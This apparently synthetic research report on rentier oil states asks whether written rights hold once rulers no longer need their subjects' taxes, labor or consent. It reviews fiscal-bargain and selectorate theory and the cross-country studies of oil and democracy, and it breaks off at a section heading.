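# Written rights in oil and mineral states, and what they suggest about elites who no longer need labor

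## What a rentier state is, and the question it is used to answer

A rentier state is one that gets a large share of its revenue from rents paid from abroad, usually for oil, gas or minerals, and little from taxing its own people. Kuwait, Iraq and Saudi Arabia are the usual examples. Such states also have constitutions or basic laws that contain guarantees, so they are useful for studying whether a legal guarantee holds once the people who could break it no longer need the cooperation of those it protects.

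Since the 1970s, researchers have mostly framed the question differently, asking why so few oil states are democracies. The usual answer, as the Carnegie Endowment (2008) summarized it, is that a government with enough unearned income may have little reason to democratize or reform. Kuwait looked like an exception in 2008, when petroleum supplied over 90 percent of government income but the country still held lively parliamentary elections. Its emir has since suspended the parliament.

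Writers on artificial intelligence have recently taken an interest in rentier states. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that if machines come to do most of the work, governments and companies will get income from the machines, much as an oil state gets it from its wells, and will have less reason to invest in people. They call this the intelligence curse.

### Rent, and the states that live on it

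In economics, rent is the income, well above the cost of production, that comes from owning a scarce resource. Suppose a barrel of oil costs $10 to bring up and sells for $70. Most of the remaining $60 is rent, and it goes to whoever owns the well, however much or little the owner works. Adam Smith wrote that high wages and profits cause high prices, while high rent results from them.

The Iranian economist Hossein Mahdavy gave the term "rentier state" its modern meaning in a 1970 study of Iran. He applied it to countries that regularly receive substantial external rents, by which he meant payments from foreign individuals, companies or governments to individuals, companies or the government at home. These rents include oil revenue, Suez Canal tolls and pipeline transit fees.

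Beblawi (1987), in *The Rentier State in the Arab World*, narrowed the idea for the new Arab oil producers, and most later writers start from his version. He set four conditions. First, rents must predominate, since every economy has some. Second, they must come from abroad, because foreign rent can sustain a country with hardly any productive sector of its own, while domestic rent only moves money around inside an economy where others are producing. Third, only a few people generate the rent, and the rest distribute or spend it, so a country that lives on tourism does not qualify if most of its people work to earn the money. Fourth, the government is the main recipient.

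The last condition differs from Mahdavy's definition, which also covers rents that go to private recipients. In *The State in Oil Rentier Economies*, Abdulla (1999) noted another difference, that Mahdavy concentrated on the state without tying it to the economy, while Beblawi put the economy first. For a question about rights, who receives the money matters most, because a ruler is independent of his subjects to the extent that income reaches the treasury without first going to them.

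Giacomo Luciani, who edited the 1987 volume *The Rentier State* with Beblawi, distinguished states by what they need from their domestic economies. A production state depends on domestic taxes, so it can expand only if its economy expands. An allocation state gets its income from abroad, and the one thing it must do at home is distribute that money.

These definitions set no percentage threshold. Mahdavy's word was "substantial", and Beblawi called it a matter of judgment. According to Beblawi, oil provided more than 90 percent of budget revenue, at least 95 percent of exports, and 60 to 80 percent of measured GDP in the Arab oil states of the 1980s, but employed no more than 2 to 3 percent of the labor force.

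By current figures, some states are close to that description and one is far from it. In the fiscal year that ended in March 2026, Kuwait took in about 13.58 billion dinars from oil and 2.87 billion from everything else, according to finance ministry data reported in Saeed's *Lower oil income widens Kuwait’s 2025-2026 fiscal gap*. Oil was thus about 83 percent of revenue, in a year when the closure of the Strait of Hormuz shut Kuwait out of the world market for a time. The business publisher Oxford Business Group put the share at 87.8 percent the year before. Iraq's finance ministry put oil at about 88 percent of federal revenue for January to November 2025, as reported in Shafaq News' *Oil exports fund 88% of Iraq’s $87B revenue in 2025* (2026). The Washington Institute (2025), an American think tank, gave more than 93 percent for Iraq, perhaps because it used different accounts.

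Saudi Arabia is the outlier. It used to be the model rentier state, but it is now doubtful that it meets the standard of the 1980s. In the first nine months of 2026, oil supplied 446.3 billion of the government's 858.9 billion riyals in revenue, or about 52 percent, according to finance ministry figures in Arab News' *Saudi Arabia posts $22.38bn budget deficit in Q3* (2026). Taxes on goods and services supplied more than a quarter. In the third quarter alone, oil's share was about 45 percent, down from about 56 percent a year earlier.

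Kuwait's spending fits Luciani's picture of allocation better than its revenue does. The finance minister planned to spend 76 percent of the 2026–27 budget on salaries and subsidies, according to Zawya's *Kuwait forecasts $31.9bln fiscal deficit in FY'26-'27 budget* (2026). He assumed an oil price of $57 a barrel and said the budget would balance at $90.50. In *Kuwait* (2026), International Monetary Fund staff described the country as an oil-dependent welfare state that has started to diversify.

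Some scholars object to the vocabulary itself. In *Oil rent, the Rentier State/Resource Curse Narrative and the GCC Countries*, Rutledge (2017) argued that "oil rent" suggests undeserved income in a way that nobody applies to cocoa or coffee, and that Western economies, which once had cheap access to other people's oil, had an interest in the idea that high rents harm the countries that collect them. She added that the six Gulf monarchies have not, compared with other states, suffered the harms the theory describes. Her article appeared in OPEC's own journal, which is a reason for some caution, but her point about the word is fair. This report uses "rent" only to classify a source of income.

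### Written rights and rights in practice

A written (de jure) right is a guarantee in a constitution or basic law, whether or not anyone honors it. A right in practice (de facto) is the protection people actually have.

In Saudi Arabia in 1992, there was a gap between written rights and the state's conduct. Early that year King Fahd announced reforms that included a constitutional text with language on human rights. Opponents replied that it did not define citizens' rights and had no mechanism for holding the king to account. In July a group of religious scholars petitioned for an end to the censorship of mail and telephone calls, house searches and torture. *Rentier Wealth, Unruly Law, and the Rise of Opposition* (Okruhlik, 1999) collects these documents. The petition contains accusations, but Okruhlik's own account agrees that only the security forces' own discretion limited them.

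People can also have entitlements that are not written down. During a boom, the Saudi ruling family gave its people free health care and schooling, cheap energy, easy loans and land for housing, all as gifts. Okruhlik found that people had come to regard these benefits as a right of citizenship. A ruler may find such an entitlement harder to withdraw than a clause about letters, and anyone who looks only at constitutions will miss it.

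### Four things a ruler may need

One reason for rulers to honor a guarantee is that the people it protects can make trouble by withholding cooperation. Rulers may need four kinds: taxes, work, military service and consent. Withholding any of these to put pressure on a ruler is called noncooperation. Oil income affects each of the four differently, and there is evidence on all of them from Saudi Arabia, where Okruhlik did a year of fieldwork and 118 interviews in 1989–90.

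The effect is clearest in taxation. A government with enough oil money does not need to tax its citizens. Okruhlik summed up the standard argument by reversing the American Revolution's slogan to "no representation without taxation." Beblawi thought that citizens who paid almost no tax also demanded far less political participation.

Oil production needs few workers, and foreigners can do much of the other work. According to Okruhlik, expatriates made up almost half of the population in states of this type, had no political power and were at the mercy of their local sponsors. But some citizens did do essential work. The Shi'a minority in Saudi Arabia's Eastern Province, where the oil is, worked in the oil economy and still had few schools and hospitals. They received development money after they rioted in 1979–80. This suggests that doing necessary work gained them little by itself, and that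 rioting helped them get some public spending.

Governments can also hire or borrow soldiers. Saudi officials often discussed conscription during the Gulf War of 1990–91 but never imposed it, and foreign troops came instead. Okruhlik remarked that foreign powers with an interest in the flow of oil may prop up a rentier state, but she left that possibility for others to study. It is awkward for the theory, because a ruler who can do without his subjects' military service may depend on a foreign army instead.

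Consent is the hardest of the four to obtain abroad. The Saudi royal family needed the approval of the senior clergy before it could bring in those foreign troops. It also needed some wider acceptance, at least in times of crisis. Saudi kings proposed an appointed consultative assembly six times between 1962 and 1991, each time after a shock: war with Yemen, an attempted coup in the air force, the assassination of King Faisal, the armed takeover of the Grand Mosque in Mecca, the death of King Khalid, and the Gulf War. Builders finished the assembly's hall in 1986, but it did not open until Fahd appointed the members in 1993. The kings evidently needed consent enough to promise an assembly after each shock, but the need did not last long enough to make them keep the promise for thirty years.

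Okruhlik drew the stronger conclusion that oil income does not make a population quiet at all. In her account, the Saudi state created its own opposition through its spending. It gave a great deal to some regions and families and little to others, which bred resentment, and it paid for the places where dissidents organized. Religious universities kept their funding through the lean years of the 1980s, and by the early 1990s, when they had a quarter of all students, they were the core of the opposition. She criticized earlier theorists for leaving politics out, writing, "Money does not spend itself." Her account is good evidence against the claim that rents buy silence, but weaker evidence about rights, since the petitioners she describes were still asking for them and the royal family still rules.

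### Dependence and abundance

Countries that count as oil-rich can differ greatly in how much they depend on oil. Oil abundance is oil income per person, while oil dependence is oil's share of government revenue or exports. If two hypothetical countries each earned $1,000 per person from oil, and the first earned another $1,000 per person from everything else and the second another $49,000, their oil abundance would be equal, but oil would be half of the first economy and 2 percent of the second.

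Ross (2015), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, reviewed hundreds of studies of whether resource wealth harms government. He noted that the United States produced more oil per head than Nigeria, but Nigeria was the exporter because richer Americans used what they produced. Dependence on oil therefore rises with poverty. If a civil war destroys farms and factories, a country becomes more oil-dependent even if it sells no more oil, so a correlation between dependence and civil war is weak evidence about the effects of oil. Ross uses the value of oil per head for this reason. He also warned that scholars have defined "natural resources" in dozens of ways, which makes it easy to choose the measure that gives the result they want.

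Dependence is still the better measure of whether a ruler needs his people's taxes, because that is a question about shares of revenue. Whether he can afford to pay them off, or to pay for police, depends more on income per person. The share of revenue is also among the hardest things to measure. Oil money arrives as royalties, corporate taxes, signing bonuses, transit fees and the profits of state companies. Some of it never reaches a central account, and governments can hide part of it by understating the value of the fuel they sell at home.

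### Oil as a natural experiment

In a natural experiment, events outside the researchers' control determine which cases receive a treatment, in a way unrelated to the outcome. The standard example is a draft lottery. Chance picks who serves, so if the men it picked later earn more or less than the men it passed over, service is probably the cause.

Oil looks a little like a lottery, because where it lies doesn't depend on a country's constitution. But comparing states with and without oil rents would isolate the effect of rents only if the rents arrived independently of the institutions a country already had, and if the states were otherwise comparable. The first condition is doubtful because oil brings in income only after somebody explores, invests and drills, and skeptics of the resource curse point out that governments influence all three. If bad rulers pump faster, oil income and bad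 rule could be correlated even if oil had no effect on how countries are ruled.

Ross argues that the bias runs in the opposite direction, because companies avoid countries with undemocratic institutions and endemic conflict, and extraction there is slower. Rich democracies have about ten times as much foreign investment in mining per square kilometer as developing countries or the former Soviet states. If so, bad politics should leave a country with less recorded oil wealth, and a link between oil and bad politics would, if anything, understate the effect. This is a convincing reply to the claim that misrule causes oil production, but a weaker one to the worry that a third factor, such as a region's colonial history or the monarchies it already had, explains both. Okruhlik made the related point that social groups that had organized before the oil money came kept their influence afterwards.

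The second requirement may be harder to meet. The natural comparison for an Arab oil monarchy is an Arab state without oil, but Beblawi observed in 1987 that the whole Arab world, including its oil-poor countries, was becoming a kind of oil economy. For much the same reason, Malik, in *Rethinking the Rentier Curse*, wants to widen the concept of rent to include foreign aid, workers' remittances and the proceeds of government manipulation of the economy. If the neighbors also live partly on rents, comparing them with the monarchy will make the effect of oil look smaller than it is. States farther away have less of this problem but differ from the monarchy in many other ways.

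Researchers can partly get around these problems in two ways. They can use events that no single government controls much, such as swings in the world oil price or the discovery of a giant field. They can also compare districts within one country, where the data are often better and the laws mostly the same. This method suits questions about local taxes and officials, but it is little help in finding out whether oil keeps an authoritarian regime in power, because all the districts have the same regime.

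## Theory: why rulers who need taxes grant rights, and what rents change

Most theories of what oil money might change start from taxes, the first of the four kinds of cooperation a ruler may need. They assume that people who pay taxes can ask for something in return.

### The fiscal bargain

Bates and Lien (1985), in *A note on taxation, development, and representative government*, turned this idea into an economic model to help explain the rise of parliaments in Western Europe. A government that wants more revenue may benefit from following its taxpayers' wishes on policy, because they will then pay more willingly. Taxpayers get better terms if they can move their assets. A merchant can move his ships and coin to another port, but a farmer can't move his field, so a king has to offer the merchant more.

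In rough outline, a king needs money, usually for a war. He could seize it, but then people would hide their wealth or move it abroad, leaving less to seize next time. Taxpayers offer to pay if he accepts a limit on his power, such as a rule that new taxes need an assembly's agreement. He accepts if he expects to collect more with the limit than he could seize without it.

A bargain that trades rights for taxes protects only people who have something to withhold. Bates and Lien concluded that particular private-sector groups can gain control over policy when a government needs revenue, and they thought their model helped explain the limits of democracy as well as its origins.

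Margaret Levi, writing about the same exchange in 1988, called the result quasi-voluntary compliance, meaning that taxpayers choose to pay but the state will force them if they don't. She argued that English kings bargained from a weaker position than French kings and so had to make concessions that French kings could avoid. *No Taxation of Elites, No Representation* (Boucoyannis 2015) quotes her and disagrees, for reasons given below.

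### Keeping the promise once the money arrives

Once a king has his money, he has a reason to break the promises he made to get it. In *Constitutions and Commitment*, North and Weingast (1989) asked what might stop him, using seventeenth-century England as their case.

Concern for his reputation might make a ruler keep his promises, since a king who cheats his lenders will find it harder to borrow later. But it doesn't protect lenders when the king is losing a war and doubts he will rule much longer, or when he finds someone else to borrow from. Edward I of England confiscated the wealth of the Jews in the late thirteenth century, once Italian merchants had begun to operate on a larger scale. Philip IV of France did the same to the Templars, a rich religious order, in similar circumstances. Both groups were safe as long as the king needed their money. A rentier theorist would expect something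 similar to happen to taxpayers when oil replaces their taxes.

James I and Charles I, the first Stuart kings of England, spent more than they collected. In 1617 James took in about £450,000 and spent about £486,000. To fill the gaps, they demanded loans under threat and repaid them when it suited them. James borrowed just under £100,000 in 1617, and the Crown did not repay it until 1628. When Charles demanded another loan in 1626, he imprisoned leading refusers or pressed them into service abroad.

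In 1624 Parliament passed a law banning the Crown from selling monopolies over existing industries, a useful source of cash, but the kings evaded the ban. North and Weingast explain that the kings could do this as long as they did not depend on Parliament for revenue. In the 1630s higher customs duties made Charles I almost solvent, and he was nearly able to do without Parliament.

A ruler who is short of money won't necessarily respect rights. He has reasons to bargain and also reasons to steal, and his choice depends on whether he can get away with stealing. The Stuarts were always short of money, which is why they took so much, and when Parliament refused them taxes, they looked harder for other sources. Charles I could not get away with it, partly because, unlike the kings of France and Spain, he had no standing army to put down the first uprising.

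After William and Mary replaced James II in the Glorious Revolution of 1688, Parliament took back the exclusive power to raise taxes, limited the Crown's independent income and stopped kings from dismissing judges at will. North and Weingast call this settlement self-enforcing, meaning that the main parties still had an interest in keeping to it after making it. William knew that Charles I and James II had both lost their thrones. He also benefited from the settlement, because Parliament gave him enough revenue to launch a major war against France, and a king with an adequate income has less reason to seize property. Government borrowing grew more than tenfold between 1688 and 1697, which North and Weingast take as a sign that lenders now trusted the state. They admit that they tell the story from the winners' side and leave out most of the religious conflict.

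### What writing a right down adds

The threat to remove a king works only if enough people will act on it at the same time. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treated the defense of rights as a coordination problem among citizens. Suppose a country has two groups, and a ruler can stay in power with the support of either one. If he robs the first group, the second may prefer to stay out, especially if he shares the proceeds. Both would be safer if each defended the other, but neither will take the risk unless it expects the other to do the same. Weingast argues that limits on a government last only if officials find it in their interest to respect them.

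A constitution can help people coordinate against a ruler who violates it because it gives them an agreed list of what counts as a breach, though it cannot enforce itself. Without such a list, one group may see a ruler's robbery of another as ordinary law enforcement.

Similar reasoning applies inside the government. *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law* (Dragu and Polborn 2013) analyzes administrators who are ordered to violate rights. An official who refuses alone will probably lose his job, but if most of them refuse, the ruler can't carry out the policy. When everyone knows the human rights laws and knows that everyone else does, each official can better predict what the others will do. Campaigners can therefore improve compliance just by making the laws better known. Officials have this power even where oil replaces taxes, although a ruler with oil money can pay them well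 to obey.

### Rulers who need only a few supporters

Besides taxpayers, a ruler has to satisfy the people who keep him in office. Selectorate theory, developed by Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, is about these people. The selectorate is everyone with a real say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the part of it whose support he needs. In a country with a directly elected president, the selectorate is more or less all adults and the winning coalition is half of them. In a monarchy or a military junta, the coalition may be a few dozen princes or generals.

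Rulers with small coalitions tend to hand out private rewards, while rulers with large ones tend to provide public goods, which benefit everybody. A ruler with $100 million to spend on 100 supporters can give them $1 million each. If he needs five million supporters, he can give them only $20 each, and they would probably prefer that he spend the money on hospitals.

Members of a small coalition also have good reason to stay loyal. A rival can offer them more money today, but once in power he will replace some of his first supporters with people he likes better. If 10,000 people are eligible for 100 places, a defector has about a 1 in 100 chance of keeping one.

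Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2008), in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, added the threat of revolution, along with a kind of income that does not depend on citizens' work. In their model, the money a leader has left over for his own purposes is:

*R* + *N* × *t* × *f*(*g*) − *p* × *g* − *W* × *z*

*R* is "free" income, such as oil rents or foreign aid. *N* is the number of taxpayers, *t* is the tax rate, and *f*(*g*) is what each of them produces, which rises with the amount of public goods, *g*. The last two terms are the leader's spending on public goods, at a price of *p*, and on private rewards worth *z* for each of the *W* members of his winning coalition.

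Press freedom, free assembly and open government are part of *g*, because informed people who can meet and talk are more productive. They also help people find out what the government is doing and organize against it, which is why Bueno de Mesquita and Smith call them coordination goods. A leader who fears a revolt can provide more public goods, so that people have less reason to rebel, or cut the coordination goods, so that rebelling is harder. Cutting them lowers *f*(*g*) and his tax revenue, but *R* stays the same.

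In the formula, the effect of oil income depends on whether it replaces taxes or only adds to them. If a ruler who finds oil keeps taxing his people as before, censorship still costs him as much in lost taxes. If he uses the oil money to abolish taxes, *t* falls to zero and censorship costs him no revenue.

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, in *Leader Survival, Revolutions and the Nature of Government Finance*, argue that a leader who cuts coordination goods has to compensate his coalition with bigger private rewards. Its members then have more to lose by leaving him and become more willing to see the coalition shrink. A leader without oil who tries to calm people with public goods has to satisfy both a public that wants those goods and a coalition that wants private rewards. He may do this by enlarging the coalition, which amounts to democratizing. Oil should therefore do the most damage where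 a ruler already depends on only a few people, and much less where he needs the votes of millions.

### A worked example

In this made-up example, two rulers each have an income of 100. Ruler A gets 80 from taxes and 20 from land he owns. Ruler B gets 5 from taxes and 95 from oil. Each is thinking of breaking a constitutional right, for example by closing the newspapers, and would value the result at 10. Repression would cost 3, and taxpayers would respond by hiding or moving their money, which would cut tax income by 30 percent. The last column adds a strike that cuts Ruler B's oil income by 15 percent.

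| | Ruler A | Ruler B | Ruler B, with an oil strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from breaking the right | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Cost of repression | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Lost taxes | 24 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Lost oil income | 0 | 0 | 14.25 |
| Total cost | 27 | 4.5 | 18.75 |
| Result | keeps the right | breaks it | keeps the right |

Closing the newspapers would gain either ruler 10. It would cost Ruler A 27, so he leaves them alone, but it would cost Ruler B only 4.5, so he closes them. The constitution, the rulers' characters and the taxpayers' anger are the same in both countries. When oil workers threaten to strike, Ruler B's cost rises to 18.75 and he leaves the newspapers open, even though he still collects almost no tax. A strike that stopped only 6 percent of his oil income would be enough to deter him.

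The result depends on the assumptions. Ruler A holds back because he expects all his taxpayers to respond together. If he thinks there is only a one in four chance that they will, his expected tax loss falls from 24 to 6, his total cost is 9, and he breaks the right. This illustrates Weingast's coordination problem. Ruler B may be able to replace the strikers. If bringing in foreign workers costs him 5 and keeps all the oil flowing, his total cost is 9.5 and he closes the newspapers after all.

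### What to expect where rulers live on rents

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, called the loss of leverage over an untaxed ruler the taxation effect. He cited research by Jill Crystal, who found that the rulers of Kuwait and Qatar became less accountable to the merchant class after the discovery of oil. He distinguished this from a spending effect, in which rulers use patronage to reduce the pressure for democracy, and a repression effect, in which they spend more on internal security. Patronage would make people less willing to withhold taxes or strike, and a stronger police force would make doing so more dangerous.

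The first rights to weaken should be those that help people organize, such as freedom of the press, freedom of assembly and access to information about the government. Violating them makes a revolt less likely to succeed, and the resulting economic damage hardly affects a ruler who lives on oil. Guarantees of health care or schooling threaten him less, and he may even want to honor them because they keep people content. Members of his coalition should also keep their privileges longer than outsiders keep their rights. Cross-country studies of repression have since measured some of these differences.

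Taxes matter in the example only because taxpayers can interrupt the ruler's income. Anyone else who can do that has the same kind of leverage, which depends on how hard they would be to replace. Oil workers have stopped production for political ends, as in Venezuela. But the oil workforce is small enough to satisfy cheaply, since a government can give 2 or 3 percent of the labor force a generous raise without giving anyone else a vote. Bates and Lien's point about taxpayers also applies to oil workers. People who can withhold something get terms for themselves, and whether anyone else benefits depends on what they ask for.

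Property rights are harder to predict. The Stuart kings committed many of their abuses to raise money. In the 1620s their agents took goods at well below market prices, a practice worth about £40,000 a year to the Crown, and in 1640 the government seized £130,000 in bullion that merchants had left in the Tower of London for safekeeping. A ruler with plenty of oil doesn't need to do this, so his subjects' savings may be safer than they would be under a poor king. But if oil wealth is the only reason their savings are safe, that safety should disappear when the price of oil falls.

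de Soysa, Krieger and Meierrieks (2020), in *Oil Wealth and Property Rights*, argue that an oil elite has a reason to keep property insecure even when it doesn't need the money. Secure property encourages new industries, and their owners may become rich enough to challenge the people who control the oil. The elite therefore prefers weak property rights, and compensates its supporters for slower growth with subsidies, government jobs and contracts, while it shuts its opponents out. Their data from 156 countries fit this account, with weaker property rights where oil wealth is higher. North and Weingast's reasoning would lead one to expect trouble mainly when revenue is short, whereas on de Soysa and colleagues' account a potential rival should feel unsafe during a boom as well.

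### Kings who taxed by force

Supporters of the fiscal bargain theory use England as their model case, but Boucoyannis thinks they have misread English history. Parliament was already fully formed by 1295, so the Stuarts' quarrels over money can't explain its origins. It also developed under strong kings. Between 1199 and 1216, King John raised more than six times as much, after inflation, as his predecessor did in thirty years. His barons forced Magna Carta on him in 1215, after years of these demands for money.

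Attending Parliament began as a duty. Great landholders held their land from the king and had to come when he summoned them. From the second half of the thirteenth century, towns and counties had to send representatives with full legal power to commit them, so that people at home could not later refuse what their representatives had accepted. Boucoyannis calls this the compellence model. It explains why countries with strong parliaments paid more tax per person, which would be puzzling if parliaments existed to limit taxes. In the 1290s England could match France in men and money with less than a fifth of France's population. In France, where kings were weaker and local groups could bargain harder, no comparable national assembly took hold.

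She is also skeptical of what people got for their taxes. Only two of Magna Carta's 63 articles dealt with taxation, and later reissues left both out. By 1400 Parliament had responded to kings' demands for taxes forty times by asking them to reconfirm the charter. In her view, people paid taxes in return for promises that kings broke decade after decade.

This argument is strong on how parliaments began, but it matters less for whether rights last. Boucoyannis accepts that bargaining can preserve and extend rights once the institutions exist, and most oil states are at that later stage, with a constitution in place and a ruler who may or may not follow it. Force also did not make kings rich. *No Taxation without Administration* describes a Crown that had great advantages in coercion, law and patronage but was still often in financial trouble, and that paid usurious interest while local elites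 borrowed cheaply.

The theory may fit the Middle East less well than England. John Waterbury, whom Ross quotes, saw little evidence that taxation there had ever led people to demand that governments account for their spending. In his view, heavy taxes had caused revolts, especially in the countryside, but no pressure for democracy. If he is right, Arab rulers had no bargain of rights for taxes to abandon when oil revenue replaced taxes. But Laurie Brand, in her study of Jordan, argued that demands for political representation grew when foreign aid and remittances fell in the 1980s, as the theory would predict.

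The two accounts of English history also lead to different expectations about an oil state that begins to tax. If the bargaining theorists are right, the ruler's need for money gives taxpayers some leverage from the start. Experimenters have since tested whether paying taxes makes people demand more. If Boucoyannis is right, the state must first be able to collect taxes, and it must collect them from the powerful, because they can stand up to a ruler. Where European nobles escaped taxation, they had little reason to support an assembly, and it withered. On her account, Saudi Arabia's taxes on goods and services should do less for rights there than a tax on princes and big merchants would.

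## Cross-country studies of oil and democracy

Specialists on the Middle East developed the theory of the rentier state from the histories of individual countries. Nearly all the region's oil-rich governments had been authoritarian since independence, so the specialists could not use those histories to separate the effect of oil from that of Islam, monarchy or colonial rule. In 2001 Ross tested the theory on countries from every region, in the article that introduced his taxation, spending and repression effects. Most later statistical work builds on that article or disputes it.

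### The first worldwide test

Ross used data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997. He scored each from 0 (complete autocracy) to 10 (full democracy), taking most scores from Polity, a dataset in which researchers rate how countries choose and constrain their chief executives. He measured dependence on oil by exports of oil, gas and coal as a share of GDP. He estimated how well that share predicted a country's score five years later, controlling for its earlier score, its income per person, the Muslim share of its population and whether it belonged to the OECD, a group of mostly Western rich countries.

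Countries that exported more fuel were less democratic five years later. A country as dependent on fuel exports as Kuwait or Nigeria was in 1995, at about 45 percent of GDP, would lose an estimated 1.5 points on the democracy scale. Exporters of food and farm products showed no such loss, which fits the theory, since farming employs many people and most of the proceeds go to private owners. Ross also found a loss for exporters of copper and other minerals, but that result did not hold up in later work, and by 2015 he described petroleum as the only resource that studies had consistently linked to less democracy.

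Ross gave the example of an imaginary country of 20 million people, with an average income of $1,720, that finds a field exporting $10 billion of oil a year, or $500 per person. Oil then makes up about 22 percent of a larger economy, which lowers the country's democracy score by 0.78 points in Ross's equation. But the country is also 29 percent richer, and because richer countries tend to be more democratic, this raises the score by 0.24 points, leaving a net loss of 0.54. The net loss would be 0.93 if the country had started with an income of $800, and only 0.16 if it had started with $8,000. This may be why large oil finds did no visible harm to democracy in Britain and Norway.

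To find out why oil had this effect, Ross added measures of each possible explanation to his equation. If oil harms democracy partly because it replaces taxes, for example, the estimated effect of oil should shrink when taxes are added. The estimate shrank by 17 percent when he added taxes, by 7 percent when he added government consumption (his measure of the spending effect), and by 6 percent when he added military budgets (his measure of repression).

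Ross also tested a modernization effect, in which oil makes a country richer without moving its people into industrial and service jobs, where they would gain the skills and independence to press for democracy. Countries with more men in industry and services were more democratic, but he found only weak evidence that oil kept people out of such jobs.

All this leaves most of oil's effect unexplained. The tax result also fits poorly with the idea of a fiscal bargain. Higher taxes were associated with more democracy a year later, but the link had faded after two or three years. Ross concluded that people respond to a tax increase right away or not at all. If taxpayers had gained lasting rights through a bargain, the link should have persisted, although his tax data were incomplete and he called these tests suggestive.

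### What would Kuwait be without oil?

In 2005 the political scientist Michael Herb asked what oil states would look like without their oil. Ross's equation in effect compares Kuwait with other countries that have the same income, and next to them Kuwait looks very undemocratic. But without oil, Kuwait would probably have been much poorer, and poor countries are often undemocratic too. When Herb accounted for the income that oil brings, he found only weak evidence that oil had a net effect on democracy.

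Alexeev and Conrad later estimated oil's effect on income differently and found that the harm still outweighed the benefit. The calculation is hard because nobody knows how much richer oil makes most countries. Ross points out that oil has obviously made Saudi Arabia far richer, but its effect on Nigeria's income is much less clear.

Herb's objection matters a great deal for deciding whether a country is better off with oil, but less for understanding what happens when rulers stop needing their subjects' taxes. The second question is about the direct effect of the rents, even if rising incomes later make up for it.

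### Comparing a country with its own past

In a footnote to the 2001 article, Ross reported that the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant when he used country fixed effects, meaning that it could easily be due to chance. This technique gives each country its own baseline to account for lasting, unmeasured differences between countries. The estimate then depends on whether a country becomes less democratic as its own oil income grows. For example, Saudi Arabia was an absolute monarchy before it exported any oil, so researchers who compare it with Sweden may wrongly attribute the monarchy to oil. Comparing Saudi Arabia with its own past avoids this mistake.

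Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, objected mainly that earlier studies failed to account for unmeasured differences of this kind. They used data on up to 168 countries from 1800 to 2006 to test whether a country's regime changed when its resource income did. They found no long-run tendency for oil or minerals to make countries less democratic, and some of their results suggested a benefit. They also examined 53 resource-reliant countries individually and concluded that resources had helped democracy or made no difference in 45 of them, leaving eight possible cases of a resource curse.

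Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, replied using the same data. They pointed out that most of the 53 countries had become more democratic over time, but so had most of the world. We can learn little about oil's effect from that trend without comparing these countries with similar ones that lacked oil. Andersen and Ross found that the countries without oil had moved much further toward democracy.

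Fixed effects also have a drawback here. Oil is supposed to keep a dictatorship from changing, but a country whose oil income and regime both stay much the same adds very little to an estimate that relies on change. The effect also doesn't always disappear when fixed effects are used. In *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, a survey of the field, Smith and Waldner (2021) describe a 2010 fixed-effects study by Silje Aslaksen, who estimated that a 10 percent rise in the value of oil extraction as a share of GDP would eventually reduce a country's political rights by about half a point on the seven-point scale published by the American organization Freedom House.

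### The 1970s

The main point of the reply was that most of the years in Haber and Menaldo's data come from a time when there were hardly any oil states. No country produced any oil between 1800 and 1860. Mexico was the first to produce $100 worth per person, in 2007 dollars, and did so in 1918. By 1949 only four countries produced that much, compared with 49 in 2006.

Until the late 1960s, even governments with oil received little of the money from it, because seven Western companies, nicknamed the Seven Sisters, took most of the rents from oil outside the West. They controlled extraction, shipping and marketing, and could keep profits from host governments through favorable contracts and the prices at which one branch of a company sold to another. Almost all oil-exporting developing countries seized the companies' assets in the 1960s and 1970s, most often between 1973 and 1976. World oil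 prices also jumped in the 1970s. Governments ended up with far more money and could sell the oil themselves instead of collecting royalties from foreign companies.

Andersen and Ross found that between 1940 and 1980, countries with at least $100 of oil income per person became democratic at almost exactly the same rate as other countries. After 1980, countries below that threshold democratized more than twice as often. When they raised the threshold to $500, the gap was fivefold. They also reran Haber and Menaldo's model, including its fixed effects, but allowed the effect of oil to change around 1980. In the later period oil strongly inhibited democratization, and the result held when they moved the break to any year between 1982 and 1990.

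This is the best evidence for the rentier theory, because the effect appears only once the rents reach the government. But it can't show that the nationalizations were responsible, because prices rose at nearly the same time and many dictatorships around the world fell in the following years. If few countries, with or without oil, were becoming democratic before then, there was little democratization for oil to prevent. For example, in a study of 46 African countries that Smith and Waldner summarize, Jensen and Wantchekon found that dependence on resources made an appreciable difference only after 1990, when the end of the Cold War set off democratic reforms across the continent.

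Joseph Wright, Erica Frantz and Barbara Geddes (2015) studied how long authoritarian regimes last and found a change at a similar date. According to Ross's review, they found that greater oil wealth made a transition to democracy less likely between 1980 and 2007 but not between 1947 and 1979. They also found that rising oil wealth makes a dictatorship less likely to fall to another dictator, perhaps because the ruler can pay the army enough to keep it loyal. They noticed that a critical part of Haber and Menaldo's analysis left out 51 autocracies, including every oil-rich state that had never made a transition to democracy.

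### A windfall and a fortune

The studies disagree partly because they test different things. Haber and Menaldo, and others who use similar methods, test whether a rise in oil income leads to a loss of democracy soon afterwards. Ross counted four such studies, and none found that it did. Studies that do find a curse mostly test whether countries with consistently high oil income are less likely to become democratic.

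Both answers could be right. One good year may make a dictator popular for a while, but it takes many good years to build a patronage system or a reserve fund that can carry him through a crisis. Similarly, richer countries are more likely to become democratic, but a spell of fast growth makes a transition less likely. In 2014, Prichard and colleagues assembled better figures on government revenue from resources. They found weak correlations with autocracy when they looked at short-term changes and much stronger ones when they looked at levels.

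I trust this explanation more because Andersen and Ross found a similar pattern with fixed effects. Comparisons of levels are the most exposed to the unmeasured differences that worried Haber and Menaldo. When Andersen and Ross allowed oil income three, five or seven years to affect a regime, instead of one, the estimated harm became much larger.

Ahmadov (2014) combined 246 estimates from 29 studies in a meta-analysis and, according to Ross, found a robust, nontrivial negative effect of oil on democracy. The correlation is therefore unlikely to come from one scholar's choice of data or method, though a flaw shared by most of the studies would also affect their average. Smith and Waldner think that better measures of oil wealth have invalidated much of the earliest work, and that very few studies credibly address the possibility that politics also affects oil.

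### Whether bad government produces oil states

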